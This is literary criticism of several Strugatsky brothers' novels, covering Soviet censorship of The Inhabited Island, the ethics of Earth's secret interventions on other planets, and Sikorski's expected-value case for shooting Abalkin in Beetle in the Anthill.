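Boris wrote later that the brothers felt disgust more than fear. They gave up their illusions and concluded that enemies of culture were governing the country, and that by communism these people meant a population that carried out the Party's instructions promptly and with pleasure. They quickly reworked the novel, under the working title *The Observer*, into a book about the fate of the intelligentsia at the end of the Middle Ages. They wrote eight pages a day, having never before managed more than five or six, and finished in June. The journal *Moskva* turned it down, and it came out the next year in a volume with *Far Rainbow*. Reba's name was originally Rebiya, an anagram of Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, until Yefremov urged the brothers to disguise it better. Yefremov called the book the best Soviet science fiction of recent years, but more orthodox critics complained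 that it slighted Marxist theory.

Boris's memoir calls for the usual caution, but the dates and letters support his account that the plan changed. The change was only partial. *Seventh Heaven* was already a story about a kind-hearted man from Earth who brings in overwhelming force at the locals' request and unknowingly commits a crime. Arkady also wanted to show how a communist in such surroundings slowly turns into a petty bourgeois while remaining a nice lad. Rumata, who nearly cuts down some men in the street and then thinks he is becoming a savage, is a darker version of the same idea. Khrushchev's visit to the exhibition gave the brothers the idea of the persecuted scholars, but they already had doubts about helping other planets.

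### Whether history repeats itself

Gerhard's larger claim is that the novel undermines historical materialism, the Marxist doctrine that societies pass through fixed economic stages. According to Marx and Engels, each stage produces the class that will overthrow it, and the series ends when the workers defeat the bourgeoisie. Soviet schools taught this as established fact, and basis theory is a thinly disguised version of it. The historians in Arkanar expect capitalism to follow feudalism, but instead they see fascism, which Marxists regarded as a product of decaying capitalism, emerge several centuries early. Gerhard agrees with the critics Elana Gomel and Simonetta Salvestroni that this calls the whole sequence into question.

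She goes further than either, arguing that the Strugatskys see history as a circle. She compares the novel with Nietzsche's idea of eternal return, which holds that if only a limited number of things can happen and time has no end, everything must happen again and again. Fascism in the novel is any regime that crushes thought, and it can come back in any century. Intellectuals are the only people able to resist it, because a state that rules by force has most to fear from critics.

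The first half of her argument is strong. Rumata says outright that the theory doesn't cover Arkanar, and the rest of the novel proves him right. Her claim that history is circular is much less convincing. One fascist coup on another planet shows that fascism can arise early, or twice, but not that all history repeats itself. The novel's own image of history is a one-way road that nobody is supposed to go back along, which hardly suggests a circle. In the prologue, Anton, Pashka and Anka, still children, find an abandoned motorway with a no-entry sign. Anton walks along it in the forbidden direction and comes back to report the skeleton of a fascist chained to a machine gun. In the epilogue, the friends recall his remark that the road ran in one direction only, like history.

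Gerhard quotes a long passage in which Rumata reflects that the scholars of Arkanar do not know the future is on their side. He no longer expects that future soon, calling it incredibly distant, but he still believes it is inevitable.

The opposite reading draws on a letter, quoted by Albanese, that the brothers sent their mother while writing the book. They explained that they were really describing a moment of contemporary history, "camouflaged" as the Middle Ages. If so, Arkanar represents the twentieth century, not a feudal society that has surprised the theorists by turning fascist, and readers can learn little from it about the order of historical stages. Albanese also cites an article that Gomel wrote nine years before supporting the other reading. In it, Gomel says that the medieval setting stands for the ignorance and cruelty that make a totalitarian coup possible, and that it doesn't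 rest on any real similarity between the historical processes.

The letter is strong evidence of what the brothers were aiming at in the spring of 1963. It doesn't fully refute Gerhard, because they also invented basis theory and gave Rumata a speech about its failure, neither of which a plain allegory of Khrushchev's Moscow needed. Šindelář suggests another way to save the theory. He says it is so comprehensive that it can accommodate almost any event and still leaves room for so-called anomalies. Don Kondor could classify Reba as one of these. But fitting Reba into the theory afterwards doesn't help an observer who wants to know beforehand whether such a man will appear.

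The failure of the theory weakens the case for waiting in Arkanar as well as the case for acting. Kondor's patience makes sense only if a better stage is on its way, and if a Reba can take over at any time, the next stage may be worse. But without the theory, an agent who acts cannot know that his own coup will lead anywhere good. Rumata never quite faces this. He tells Kondor that the theory has broken down, yet he later refuses to give Arata weapons because he is sure he knows how the revolution will turn out.

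## Overthrowing a tyranny and ending a war: The Inhabited Island and The Kid from Hell

Rumata told Doctor Budakh that Earth could change everyone in Arkanar by radio, but he refused to do it. On Saraksh, where *The Inhabited Island* (1969) takes place, the local rulers have built their own transmitters and use them on the whole population. Maxim Kammerer, a good-natured young man from Earth who is there by accident, blows up the control centre. He then learns that another man from Earth has been working secretly on the planet and was counting on using the transmitters himself.

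### The towers

Saraksh is about as advanced as mid-twentieth-century Earth and has recently fought a nuclear war. Its rivers are radioactive, nobody can see the stars, and the air distorts the view so much that people think they live on the inside of a sphere. *La obra de los hermanos Strugatski* (Hanych Stopets, 2023), a Spanish doctoral thesis on the brothers and Soviet censorship, quotes Maxim's first impressions from a train. He sees grey fields, sooty stations and thin, ragged women who watch the carriages go by, and he notices that his fellow passengers are always either irritable or depressed.

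A group called the Unknown Fathers governs the country. According to the official story, they were young officers who seized power because they did not want to die in a nuclear war on their generals' orders. The fighting stopped, although nobody signed a peace treaty. The Fathers claim to protect the people from mutants, savages, hostile neighbours and "degens" (short for degenerates), terrorists who sometimes blow up the anti-missile towers across the country.

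The real purpose of the towers is to broadcast radiation that affects the brain, at two strengths. The weak signal is constant and dulls people's critical judgement, so they believe what the government tells them. But they can still see how they live, and the contradiction between what they see and what they believe wears on their nerves. Twice a day, a much stronger signal relieves this strain, and people drop whatever they are doing to sing, dance and shout their devotion to the Fathers.

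A minority, the degens, keep their judgement, but the strong signal gives them terrible headaches. They make convenient enemies because the towers expose them twice a day. Таран notes that the Legion, the regime's guard, judges a man by whether he sings patriotic songs during a session or writhes in pain. Ordinary degens don't know what the towers do to everyone else. They attack the towers because of the pain, and other people take the attacks as proof that degens want to leave the country open to enemy missiles.

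The Fathers are degens too. They more or less have to be, since a ruler who responded to the signal would believe his own propaganda. So everyone in the country who can think clearly either belongs to the government or is threatened by it. Таран adds that only intellectuals and criminals on Saraksh go by nicknames, and thinks the parallels between rulers and bandits are obvious.

Don Reba in Arkanar had to hunt down people who could read, because they might criticise him. The Fathers can tolerate educated people as long as the radiation works on them. Gai Gaal, the corporal who befriends Maxim, is a scientist's son and lives with an uncle who is a distinguished palaeontologist. Gai is intelligent and decent, and he believes everything the Fathers tell him.

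### From recruit to rebel

Maxim's friends and relations on Earth think him something of a failure, because amateur space exploration doesn't count as a serious occupation. Šindelář sees this as a rather unflattering origin for Progressorship. Earth satisfies everyone's needs, and people without a gift for science or art can get bored. Some go to look at unknown planets, so the first person from Earth another civilization meets may well be, in effect, a tourist. Vadim and Anton landed on Saula in much the same way.

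Soon after Maxim lands, the locals destroy his ship, mistaking it for an automatic weapon left over from the war. He imagines himself as Robinson Crusoe among friendly natives, but he has landed near a labour camp. The commanding officer takes him for an amnesiac and sends him to a research institute, which treats him as a mental patient. He escapes by accident and ends up in the capital.

The signal has no effect on Maxim, so he doesn't understand the singing he sees. He comes from a world without crime or war, and when Gai suggests that he join the Legion to protect the people, he agrees. Then an officer orders him to execute some captured degens, one of them a woman. Maxim refuses, and the officer shoots him and leaves him for dead.

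Maxim survives, joins the underground and helps to destroy a tower. The authorities catch him and send him to the camp near where he first landed. There another prisoner, a senior member of the underground, finally explains the radiation to him. From then on, his only aim is to stop it.

Hanych Stopets compares Maxim with Rumata. Both come from a peaceful world and find themselves under a regime that keeps people from thinking, but Rumata agonises over whether to interfere, while Maxim is sure that no such government should exist. She says he is ready to free the people of Saraksh by force if necessary. This captures his confidence, but the regime is already using force on nearly everyone's brain. A man who stops it isn't imposing a belief on anybody, though he may still do them great harm.

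### Looking for an army

Maxim is less reckless than he seems at the end. He first escapes to the radioactive wasteland in the south and tries to raise an army among the mutants there. They refuse because any war he could lead would probably destroy what is left of their society. He then considers turning to the Island Empire, a strong power overseas, but gives up the idea when he finds evidence that its forces routinely massacre people.

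Meanwhile the Fathers start what they hope will be a small, victorious war against Honti, a neighbouring country. Maxim gives himself up, the authorities put him in a penal battalion, and many of his friends die in the attack. He himself barely survives a nuclear explosion. An agent of one of the Fathers, a man known as the Wanderer, then helps him back to the capital, where he clears his name and gets a good job in a secret research institute. (The nickname has nothing to do with the alien Wanderers.)

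Maxim's chance comes from another of the Fathers, the state prosecutor, nicknamed Smarty. The control centre stands behind a field that causes such despair that no native of the planet can get through it, but Smarty has worked out that Maxim is immune. He tells Maxim where the centre is and wants him to capture it and turn the broadcasts against the other Fathers, so that Smarty can rule alone. Maxim pretends to agree, then goes in and destroys the centre.

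### The professional's reply

The Wanderer catches up with Maxim and turns out to be Rudolf Sikorski, a professional agent from Earth who later runs COMCON-2. Sikorski is furious because he has been trying to improve life on Saraksh gradually from inside its government, and Maxim has just ruined his plans.

Sikorski tells Maxim what he did not know. People have grown dependent on the radiation, and now that it has stopped, up to a fifth of them may go mad. The country faces economic collapse, famine and anarchy. Radioactive contamination is everywhere, and there are not enough doctors or medicine. The Island Empire is preparing to invade the continent. Sikorski had meant to stop the invasion by broadcasting the signal that causes despair, but can no longer do so. He orders Maxim to leave the planet.

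Maxim refuses. He will stay and help with whatever has to be done, but he is still glad the centre is gone, because people can now decide their own future. He is determined to stop anyone from building another, however good their intentions.

The novel ends around here, so readers never learn how many people went mad or whether the Empire landed. Sikorski is hardly neutral, since Maxim has just wrecked his work. But he knows the country far better than Maxim does, and Maxim has no answer to Sikorski's list.

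Sikorski's case rests partly on the number of people at risk. If he is right about the withdrawal, up to a fifth of the inhabitants could lose their minds, with almost nobody to look after them. Stockpiling food and medicine before switching off the towers might save many of them. Maxim's destruction of the centre is also irreversible, whereas Sikorski could still have blown it up later if he had come to agree with Maxim. That is a good reason to have tried Sikorski's plan first.

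Waiting also killed people. While the towers stood, the Legion went on shooting degens, and the Fathers had just wasted a great many lives in Honti. Sikorski was one of the Fathers throughout, and either could not stop the killing or thought it not worth risking his position. He also could not find out whether people wanted his gradual transition. As long as the radiation lasted, most of them would agree with anything the government said, so their agreement would not show what they wanted. The degens could have given him an honest opinion, but only if he had told them the truth.

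Smarty is the other weak point in the slow plan. The plan needed the transmitters to stay in fairly good hands for years, but Smarty, one of the Fathers, was already plotting to take them for himself. If Maxim had refused him or asked for time to think, Maxim would probably have lost his only way into the centre, and Smarty would have kept looking for another way in.

All this is a good case for destroying the centre soon, but a weaker one for doing so without consulting anyone who knew what would follow. Maxim did not know there was anyone to consult. He worked in the Wanderer's own institute, but nobody there told him that a man from Earth was in charge. Sikorski had hidden his origin so well that Maxim, also from Earth, took him for another tyrant. One conversation between them might have saved Sikorski's plan, or improved it.

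### How professionals work

According to Šindelář, keeping such secrets is normal for professional Progressors, who expect the locals to be hostile to foreigners. Only a handful of gifted scientists and trusted politicians on the planet know who they are. Each agent has an invented biography, and planners on Earth work out in advance how well his values fit the local ones. To improve the fit, he undergoes what the brothers call psychological conditioning. None of the books describes it in detail, but it seems to involve rehearsing situations he may meet. It suppresses his natural disgust at coarseness and violence and instills the principles of the society he will enter. Another procedure reverses the conditioning when he returns to Earth.

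This looks like Earth's answer to men like Rumata, who could not bear what they saw. Later planners made the agents better able to bear it, which is easier than changing the missions. But disgust is also useful, because an agent who no longer feels it may find it hard to tell when his patience has become complicity, especially if he sits in a government like that of the Fathers.

Šindelář reads *The Inhabited Island* as depicting the last days of amateur intervention. After several tragic incidents, the World Council restricted tourist trips to unexplored parts of the galaxy and made Progressorship a profession with rules. It also gave up drastic action. Agents were to steer feudal and early capitalist societies towards communism by steady, barely noticeable pressure, with as little bloodshed as possible.

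Such a programme makes sense only if these societies ought to become communist. The professionals rely on basis theory for this assumption, and Šindelář says they work without hesitation or remorse because they cannot let themselves doubt it. He wonders what would become of them if communism turned out to suit only the people of Earth. Maxim needs no theory of history, only the belief that nobody should control other people's minds by radio. Once that control ends, the people of Saraksh can choose whether to become communists.

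### The Sorcerer on conscience

The sharpest criticism of Maxim comes from the Sorcerer, a sage among the planet's mutants. He tells Maxim that every social order has laws, which arise from what huge numbers of people want and can change only when they want something else. The existing order pains Maxim's conscience, the Sorcerer says, so his reason hurries to look for ways of changing it and can no longer tell the real good of the masses from an imaginary one that his conscience dictates. To the possible objection that people where Maxim comes from can't live with a bad conscience, the Sorcerer replies, "Well, stop living."

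He means that a man in moral pain wants it to stop, and tends to believe that whatever stops it is also good for everybody else. This is a fair warning for anyone from Noon Earth, where people have had little practice living with injustice. The explosion relieves Maxim but may make the people in the streets below feel much worse.

The Sorcerer's argument is flawed when applied to the towers. He wants Maxim to respect what the masses want, but on this continent the towers create a large part of it, and nobody can know what these people really want until the broadcasts stop. His argument works much better against the invasions Maxim had been considering. It also works against Sikorski, who has the calm the Sorcerer recommends, presumably with the help of conditioning, and who also decides by himself what is good for the masses.

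Two of the critics disagree about Maxim's actions on Saraksh. Šindelář credits him with an "indisputable moral victory". In Šindelář's view, Maxim has no mission there. He lives on the planet, wants his home to be better, and risks his life without expecting any help from Earth. Šindelář thinks this suffering has earned Maxim the right to act and speak for all the inhabitants. Таран thinks hardly anything Maxim does there is sensible, and compares his adventures to a thrashing accompanied by moral lectures, first from the locals and then from Sikorski. Таран writes that nobody can make people happy in secret or by force, or save a planet from the outside, and that blowing up the centre will not get rid of the main evil.

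Šindelář is right that the risk matters. A man who has to live with the results of his actions has a reason to be careful, and Maxim stays to face them. But his suffering gives him only a say in what happens, not the right to decide for everyone else. He is also not quite the ordinary resident, distinguished only by strength and endurance, that Šindelář describes. He recovers after being shot and left for dead, and he walks through a field that no native can enter. The people of Saraksh could not have destroyed the centre without him.

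Taran's objection to secrecy applies to Maxim too, since he kept working for the underground while he held his post at the institute. It applies more strongly to Sikorski, whose whole plan depended on hiding from the people that a man from Earth was among their rulers. The political writer Boris Mezhuev has called the novel a tale of enlightened authoritarianism. On the evidence in the book, Sikorski was right about the dangers, but it was his own fault that Maxim didn't know about them.

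### 896 changes

The brothers began *The Inhabited Island* in 1967 as a rest from politics. The authorities had just turned down two of their books, and according to Hanych Stopets, the brothers decided to write a simple adventure story with nothing serious in it. They had made a similar plan for *Hard to Be a God*, but both novels became more serious than they had planned.

The magazine *Neva* printed the novel in the spring of 1969, and the book followed in 1971. Author Wars' *Obitaemyi ostrov*, a bibliographic listing, says that the magazine text was already censored and that the brothers had to alter it further for the book. Hanych Stopets puts the total at 896 corrections. The figure gives some idea of the work involved, but it counts minor and major changes alike.

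Many of the changes, which she quotes from Boris Vishnevsky's book on the brothers, removed anything that might remind readers of home. The hero, a Russian named Maxim Rostislavsky, became a German named Maxim Kammerer. Pavel Grigorievich became Sikorski, who now called Maxim a fool and a snotty brat in German. Tanks became *Panzerwagen*. The words for prisoners, medals and counter-intelligence disappeared, along with lollipops, prawn salad and the footcloths that Russian soldiers wore instead of socks.

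In the censored version, the Unknown Fathers became the Fire-bearing Creators, and those who went by names such as Papa, Father-in-law and Brother-in-law became Chancellor, Count and Baron. The change was a loss because the original names made the dictators sound like relatives who claim to know what is best for the children. Maxim objects to the same claim when Sikorski makes it.

The disguise may not have worked. Таран, who uses the censored names, still takes the Creators' seizure of power as a hint at the October Revolution. Helen Saltz Jacobson's 1977 English translation, *Prisoners of Power*, follows the censored text, but Kirkus Reviews, quoted by the distributor of the new *Inhabited Island*, still found "demented autocracy" in it. The plot depends on a signal that makes people love their government, so no editor could have removed the signal and kept the novel.

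Boris restored most of the original in 1992 but kept a few of the changes because the brothers had come to like them. The hero, who by then had appeared as Kammerer in two more novels, remained a German. The uncensored text first appeared in English in 2020, when Chicago Review Press published *The Inhabited Island* in Andrew Bromfield's translation.

### Moving a people in secret

After this the brothers returned to the brighter side of the Noon Universe, where editors were less likely to see parallels with their own country. *Space Mowgli* (1971) takes place in 2160, when Earth is trying to save the inhabitants of a doomed planet called Panta. Twelve teams of ecologists are preparing an empty planet, Ark, as their new home. Earth apparently plans to move the Pantians without their noticing. The case for secret help is very strong here, since the Pantians will die if they stay. But they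 would have no say in leaving, and Earth would have to keep up the deception forever, or at least until a Pantian noticed that the stars were different.

The project runs into trouble because Ark is inhabited. One of the teams finds a boy there, the only survivor of a ship from Earth that crashed years before. He believes he has always lived alone, but a non-humanoid civilization has kept him alive without showing itself. Gennady Komov, the Captain from room 18 in *Noon*, wants to reach that civilization through the boy. His colleague Maya Glumova can't bear what this does to the child and, by Таран's account, tries to turn him against human beings so that they will leave him in peace. While planning their own secret rescue, the people from Earth have interrupted another that seems to have been going rather well.

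### The soldier in Kornei's house

The central character of *The Kid from Hell* (1974) is a person Earth has helped. Gag (Gack in the English translation) is a cadet in the Fighting Cats, an elite unit of the Alai Duchy on the planet Giganda, where the duchy is at war with an empire. In the first chapter he fights off a column of tanks and is dying of his wounds when Kornei Yashmaa, a Progressor, takes him to Earth. Doctors there cure him, and Kornei gives him a room in his house.

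Gag has plenty to eat on Earth and nobody orders him about, but he hates living there. Hanych Stopets says that Gag finds Earth too calm and feels useless because he is only good at fighting. He drills the household robot, Dramba, like a recruit and has it dig trenches. He doesn't believe what Kornei tells him about his home country, and wants only to get back to his unit.

Gag asks the robot Dramba what it would do if he and Kornei gave it contradictory orders. Dramba answers that it would obey Kornei, because Kornei sees, knows, understands and can do more. Таран takes this as the general rule on the Strugatskys' Earth, where authority supposedly belongs to whoever is wisest and most responsible. As a soldier, Gag is used to obeying superiors, but in his army a cadet can hope to become an officer. He has no such hope of catching up with Kornei.

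Meanwhile Earth's Progressors secretly end the war on Giganda. The story stays with Gag, so readers learn little about how they do it. This is perhaps the easiest intervention in the cycle to defend. It saves the lives of a great many young men, and the Progressors don't have to remake anybody or wait for a theory of history to come true.

Gag is outraged. He was ready to die for his duke, and his friends did die. Now it appears that strangers in comfortable houses could end the war whenever they liked, as teachers break up a playground fight. They have made his sacrifice look silly and expect him to be grateful.

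The better answer to Gag is that the war was not his alone. The people being bombed on both sides had at least as good a claim to a say in it, and most of them would presumably have voted to stop. It is also true that Gag's loyalty is the product of a military school that took him as a boy, and that Earth need not give it much weight. But that is awkward for Kornei to say, since boarding schools formed his own convictions too.

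Dang, another refugee from Alai, is one of these people. He has lost his father, a scientist who studied fish, and his mother, who died in an air raid. He feels closer to the people of Earth than to his own countrymen. Gag can't understand why a fellow Alaian should hate him, but to Dang he stands for everything that is wrong with their planet. The two people in the novel whom Earth has helped therefore have opposite opinions of it, both for good reasons. Accounts that treat Gag as the voice of Giganda tend to leave out Dang's reasons.

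Gag cooperates with Kornei to some extent, advising him on the details of a plan to rescue an Alai mathematician whose work is as good as anything on Earth, and in some respects better. Kornei is still choosing scholars to rescue, as Rumata did in Arkanar. In the end, Gag builds an automatic rifle and demands to go home, and Kornei sends him.

Critics disagree about what Gag's stay on Earth has done for him. Šindelář writes that Earth cured and educated Gag to influence his society through him, and that the attempt failed. In his reading, Gag is drawn back into the war, and only occasional moments of sympathy distinguish him from everyone else. Šindelář also places Giganda in the early Middle Ages, which is hard to reconcile with the tanks, so his account of this book calls for some caution. Hanych Stopets is more hopeful. She thinks a better world can't always change someone from a worse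 one but may leave them with some doubt, and she points out that Gag wants to see what is happening in his country before he becomes a soldier again.

The last scene supports her. Gag is walking along a muddy road in Alai when he meets a doctor whose lorry, full of medicine for a stricken town, has got stuck, and he helps push it. If Earth did plan to work through him, this is a small result. But nobody from Earth has told him to help, and the doctor is one of his own people.

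## Killing a man on suspicion: Beetle in the Anthill

In *Beetle in the Anthill*, Kornei Yashmaa, the Progressor who took Gag into his house, turns out to be one of thirteen people who began life as embryos in an alien container. Lev Abalkin, also a Progressor, is another. In June 2178 Rudolf Sikorski, the head of COMCON-2, shoots Abalkin dead in a museum because he suspects that the Wanderers have hidden a programme in him, and Sikorski never finds out whether they have.

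Earth now has to consider whether someone has sent it a secret agent, and the men considering this learned their trade as Progressors.

### The foundlings

People from Earth found the container, which they call the sarcophagus, on an unnamed planet and attributed it to the Wanderers. It was also an incubator. Earth let the embryos inside develop, and they became apparently ordinary children. Abalkin and Kornei were both born on 6 October 2138.

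The sarcophagus comes with a heavy amber-coloured case that has thirteen sockets. Eleven hold grey discs about seven centimetres across, and two are empty. Each disc carries a different sign. When the children were between ten and twelve, each developed a birthmark at the elbow in the shape of one of these signs. Abalkin's looks like the Cyrillic letter Ж, or the Japanese character for thirty. The few people who know about the discs call them detonators, a name based on a theory for which they do not yet have any evidence.

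These few people kept the children's origins from them and steered them into work as far from Earth as possible. The public information bank lists a mother and father for Abalkin, but his secret file doesn't mention any parents.

### File 07

Sikorski hands this file to Maxim Kammerer, who destroyed the control centre on Saraksh and now works for COMCON-2. The file consists of 273 sheets of paper, a material Kammerer has not handled for twenty years, and he is not allowed to copy them. The first sheet sets out Abalkin's life. At his boarding school in Syktyvkar he leaned towards animal psychology, the theatre and ethnolinguistics. The professional assessment recommended animal psychology and the theoretical study of alien life, but he went to a school for Progressors.

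Abalkin's teachers seem to have easily found his main talent, as the High Theory of Upbringing requires, but somebody then sent him elsewhere for reasons unrelated to that talent.

For a few years he did get work that suited him. At twenty-one he was running Earth's programme with the Golovans, an intelligent dog-like people from Saraksh, and later he crossed a dead city on the planet Hope with one of them, Shchekn. Then he was retrained and sent under cover. On Giganda he looked after a marshal's hounds and became master of the hunt to the Duke of Alai, the ruler Gag was ready to die for. On Saraksh he worked his way up from prisoner in one of the Island Empire's concentration camps to cipher clerk at its naval headquarters. He had registered no address on Earth for eighteen years, and doctors had kept him under observation since the year of his birth.

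In a crumpled note in the file, someone tells "Rudi" not to worry that two of "our twins" have met on Giganda, because the meeting was purely accidental and had no consequences, and measures have already been taken. The twins are numbers 07 and 11, and the second is presumably Kornei. Both men were risking their lives for Earth while somebody there worried that they had met.

### Six days

On 28 May Abalkin's doctor, Kurt Loffenfeld, flies out to give him a routine examination. The next day Abalkin arrives alone at Earth's base on Saraksh in the doctor's boat. He reports that the Empire's counter-intelligence caught and killed Loffenfeld, that he doesn't know how it happened, and that he gave himself away trying to recover the body. The commander thinks Abalkin is close to a breakdown and, at his urgent request, puts him on a scheduled flight to Earth.

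Abalkin returns with his commander's permission, though against the wishes of people he has never heard of, and fails to register his arrival. Kammerer considers this a minor breach of the rules, so he is puzzled when Sikorski gives him five days to find Abalkin, working alone, without letting Abalkin see him or telling any colleague. Sikorski compares the case to Saraksh, where he once chased a young fool called Mak and arrived too late. He says they must not be late this time, because the planet is Earth.

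Abalkin spends his few days at home visiting people. He sees Maya Glumova, whom he loves and who now works at the Museum of Extraterrestrial Cultures. He asks Shchekn whether he differs from the other people Shchekn has worked with. He also calls on Isaac Bromberg, an elderly historian of science, who collects tattoos as a hobby and notices the mark on Abalkin's arm.

Early on 4 June Sikorski and Kammerer wait for Abalkin in the dark museum, with the case of detonators under a bright shawl as bait. Kammerer's orders are to seize Abalkin as soon as he touches the shawl. Then Kammerer sees that Sikorski has had a pistol in his hand all along, and he knows that Sikorski never draws one just to frighten people. Bromberg blunders in instead, knocking over exhibits. He has recognised the mark and wants to compare it with the disc.

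Abalkin later comes to Sikorski of his own accord and learns about his origin. He demands to be left alone. Sikorski tells Kammerer to follow Abalkin and goes to the museum himself. Kammerer tries to persuade Abalkin to leave Earth for his own safety, but Abalkin refuses. He enters the museum, Sikorski fires three times, and Abalkin dies on the floor just short of his detonator.

The novel's epigraph is a very small boy's rhyme about beasts that stand near a door and die when people shoot at them.

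### What COMCON-2 may do

COMCON-2 is a commission for control, and by Kammerer's account its powers are modest. It never forbids anything itself, because its staff don't know enough science. The World Council decides which research is too dangerous and bans it, and COMCON-2 enforces the ban and keeps the results from leaking.

The Council has had some reason for its bans. The worst case in the book is the Massachusetts machine, in which a new, non-human civilization appeared and began to gain strength as the researchers watched. Another is the work of Jonathan Pereira, who voluntarily gave up theoretical eugenics and advised the Council to close the field. Bromberg learned the details of his theory and talked about them. Five gifted young scientists in Bamako then nearly completed an experiment to produce a new kind of superman.

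In principle, the Council makes the decisions and a small service enforces them, but in the museum Kammerer learns that the service has gone much further. About forty years earlier, around the time the thirteen children were born, Sikorski helped run Operation Mirror and was responsible for keeping it secret. It was a worldwide exercise in repelling an invasion, presumably by the Wanderers. Millions of people took part without knowing it, and several died.

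Sikorski's methods in the Abalkin case go beyond enforcing other people's decisions. He has respected people pressure the museum's director into closing the building to its own scholars, and he gets in with a magnetic picklock. He says that several others know about the case, but Kammerer will never meet them. Taran holds both the World Council and COMCON-2 responsible for the repressive decisions, so the secret was probably never Sikorski's alone. But a council can't supervise a search that only a tiny circle knows about, and Sikorski himself investigates Abalkin, judges him and shoots him at the museum.

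Kammerer does mention one other check. He thinks that Bromberg, however unbearable, serves as a "control over the control", and that Sikorski is fair-minded enough to know it. The check is weak, because Bromberg can complain, publish and insist on the formalities but has no right to see a file or stop an operation. By Kammerer's own account, he can't seriously hinder the service. Bromberg learned about Abalkin only because he happened to be interested in tattoos.

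### Bromberg against secrets

Bromberg belongs to the extreme wing of a movement for the freedom of science. Its founder was Lamondois, presumably the physicist who used up Rainbow's energy. The extremists hold that people will sooner or later carry out every discovery they can. They think society should then control the consequences, spend whatever energy that takes and accept the risk, but never forbid the work, because moral bans in science do more harm than any shock the science could cause.

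Kammerer asks what happens when nobody can foresee the consequences, or when people foresee them perfectly well and still can't control them. The Wave on Rainbow is an obvious case. (He admits that it shocked him to read about the Tagorans, an alien people who have followed these principles strictly since their first industrial revolution.)

Bromberg's case against secrecy is better than his case against bans, and doesn't depend on it. In the museum he tells Sikorski that it is immoral for one man to believe he has been chosen to decide what stays hidden. Sikorski replies that a normal person who comes across a secret should remember that he isn't living in the Middle Ages, and work out that nobody is keeping it out of spite or on a whim. He is arguing that people should trust the service because Earth is a good society. He may be right about the motives, but well-meaning people also make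 mistakes, and outsiders can't correct mistakes they don't know about.

Bromberg also knows how the secrecy has harmed scholars. One has unique results on the anatomy and physiology of the Cro-Magnons, prehistoric people of Europe, but can't publish them because they would lead back to the sarcophagus. Another worked out how the sarcophagus functions. His colleagues think he discovered the principle himself, and he can't correct them. He was so ashamed of the credit that he left science and now paints mediocre landscapes.

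The Bamako experiment counts heavily against Bromberg, who released a dangerous theory and seems to have learned nothing from the result. He also wants everything about Earth's old work on androids published, regardless of the privacy of the scientists or the androids. But Abalkin's birth is a different kind of secret from Pereira's theory, which any reader could try to use to build something. Knowing that Abalkin, a cipher clerk, had come from an alien incubator would not help anyone build anything, and he had the best claim to know it.

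Taran sides entirely with Bromberg. He thinks everyone else in this world can no longer understand other people's behaviour, and only Bromberg sees that the authorities have done something inhumane on supposedly humane grounds. One of these grounds was personal privacy, a serious right on this Earth, where the information bank holds only what people choose to disclose about themselves. The right normally keeps a person's affairs from strangers, but the authorities used it to keep Abalkin from learning about his own.

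The phrase "everybody else" is unfair to Kammerer, who is uneasy about the assignment from the first hour and finally tries to save Abalkin's life. Bromberg is not much concerned with Abalkin as a person. When he realises who his visitor was, he crows that Abalkin is now his and looks forward to a long talk.

### What the Wanderers might have wanted

The most innocent possibility is that somebody stored human embryos in the sarcophagus in prehistoric times, perhaps in case the species died out, and never came back for them. The Cro-Magnon research fits this, since it suggests that the embryos are very old. The discs are harder to explain this way, because a store of embryos wouldn't need marks that appear on the children's arms years later.

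Kammerer thinks the affair may be a psychological test. He compares the Wanderers to someone who drops a beetle into an anthill to watch the ants rush about. The beetle means the ants no harm, and all the commotion comes from them. This would explain why the foundlings have done nothing alarming for thirty-nine years and why the marks are so conspicuous, but the theory would also fit almost any other evidence. If Kammerer is right, Earth's best response is to stay calm, and a shooting is about the worst result the test could produce.

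Sikorski answers that the animal might be a weasel in a henhouse. Kozlov's (2024) dissertation on the brothers' changing ideology, *Преобразование идеологических парадигм в творчестве братьев Стругацких*, quotes the passage in which this idea first occurs to him. Sikorski imagines a creature identical to a human being in body, reasoning and feeling, which lives among people without knowing that it carries a terrible programme. One day the programme switches on and destroys the human being in it.

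Sikorski's evidence is the marks, the discs, Loffenfeld's death, Abalkin's return and his path towards the museum. He also counts the behaviour of the Golovans. Shchekn, once Abalkin's friend, says that his people will never give Abalkin refuge and that the matter concerns only Earth. Sikorski is delighted with this report and says that Abalkin's intentions don't matter, only the Golovans' reaction. The Golovans might have sensed something in Abalkin, but they might also have noticed that Earth's secret service was hunting him and preferred to stay out of it.

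The Wanderers' actions elsewhere are also ambiguous. On Hope, the inhabitants had ruined their environment so badly that it disrupted their genes. Children grew normally until twelve, looked thirty-five at sixteen, and usually died of old age at nineteen. The Wanderers led most of the population, billions of people, out through tunnels between spaces. It was their first active intervention known to Earth, and it seems to have been a rescue. But nobody knows where those people are now, and someone in charge of Earth's security could find that almost as worrying as an attack.

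### The sum

Sikorski is sure that nobody, least of all himself, has the right to dismiss such a danger as very improbable or fantastic, and he doesn't calculate the risk. He says COMCON-2's people are allowed to look like ignoramuses and superstitious fools, but they must not underestimate a danger. If the house smells of sulphur, he says, they have to assume a devil is about and start producing holy water on an industrial scale.

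An invented example makes the reasoning behind this easier to examine. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that Abalkin will cause the death of all ten billion people on Earth. The expected loss from leaving him alone is then

10,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000,000 lives.

Shooting him takes one life. Sikorski could greatly overestimate the danger, and shooting him would still lose fewer lives in expectation than sparing him. If the chance of disaster is one in a billion, sparing him has an expected loss of ten lives. The expected losses are equal only when the chance is one in ten billion.

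That should make a reader suspicious, although it also makes the argument look very robust. Nobody can tell whether the chance of a hidden programme is one in ten thousand or one in a hundred billion, because there has never been another case to count. The calculation favours killing for almost any figure a worried person is likely to name, so the arithmetic only makes a conclusion reached from worry look respectable.

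The example also leaves out the possibility that the programme is benevolent. If the Wanderers could hide a programme that kills ten billion people, they could also hide one that saves them, and on Hope they apparently did save a whole population. If that possibility also has one chance in 10,000, shooting Abalkin would lose as many expected lives as it would save, a million in each case. Sikorski lacks the evidence about what the Wanderers want that he would need to treat one possibility as more likely than the other.

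Sikorski's arithmetic also applies to other people. Kornei comes from the same container, and in *The Kid from Hell* he has a house on Earth, where nothing terrible happens. By Sikorski's arithmetic that is no reason to spare him, since his programme may be late. Bromberg is a candidate too, because his indiscretion nearly led to a new species of superman and he fully intends to be indiscreet again. If the chances were real, a defender of the arithmetic could accept even this and say that saving a planet justifies a few innocent deaths. But with invented chances, the service would kill innocent people for no benefit that anyone could identify.

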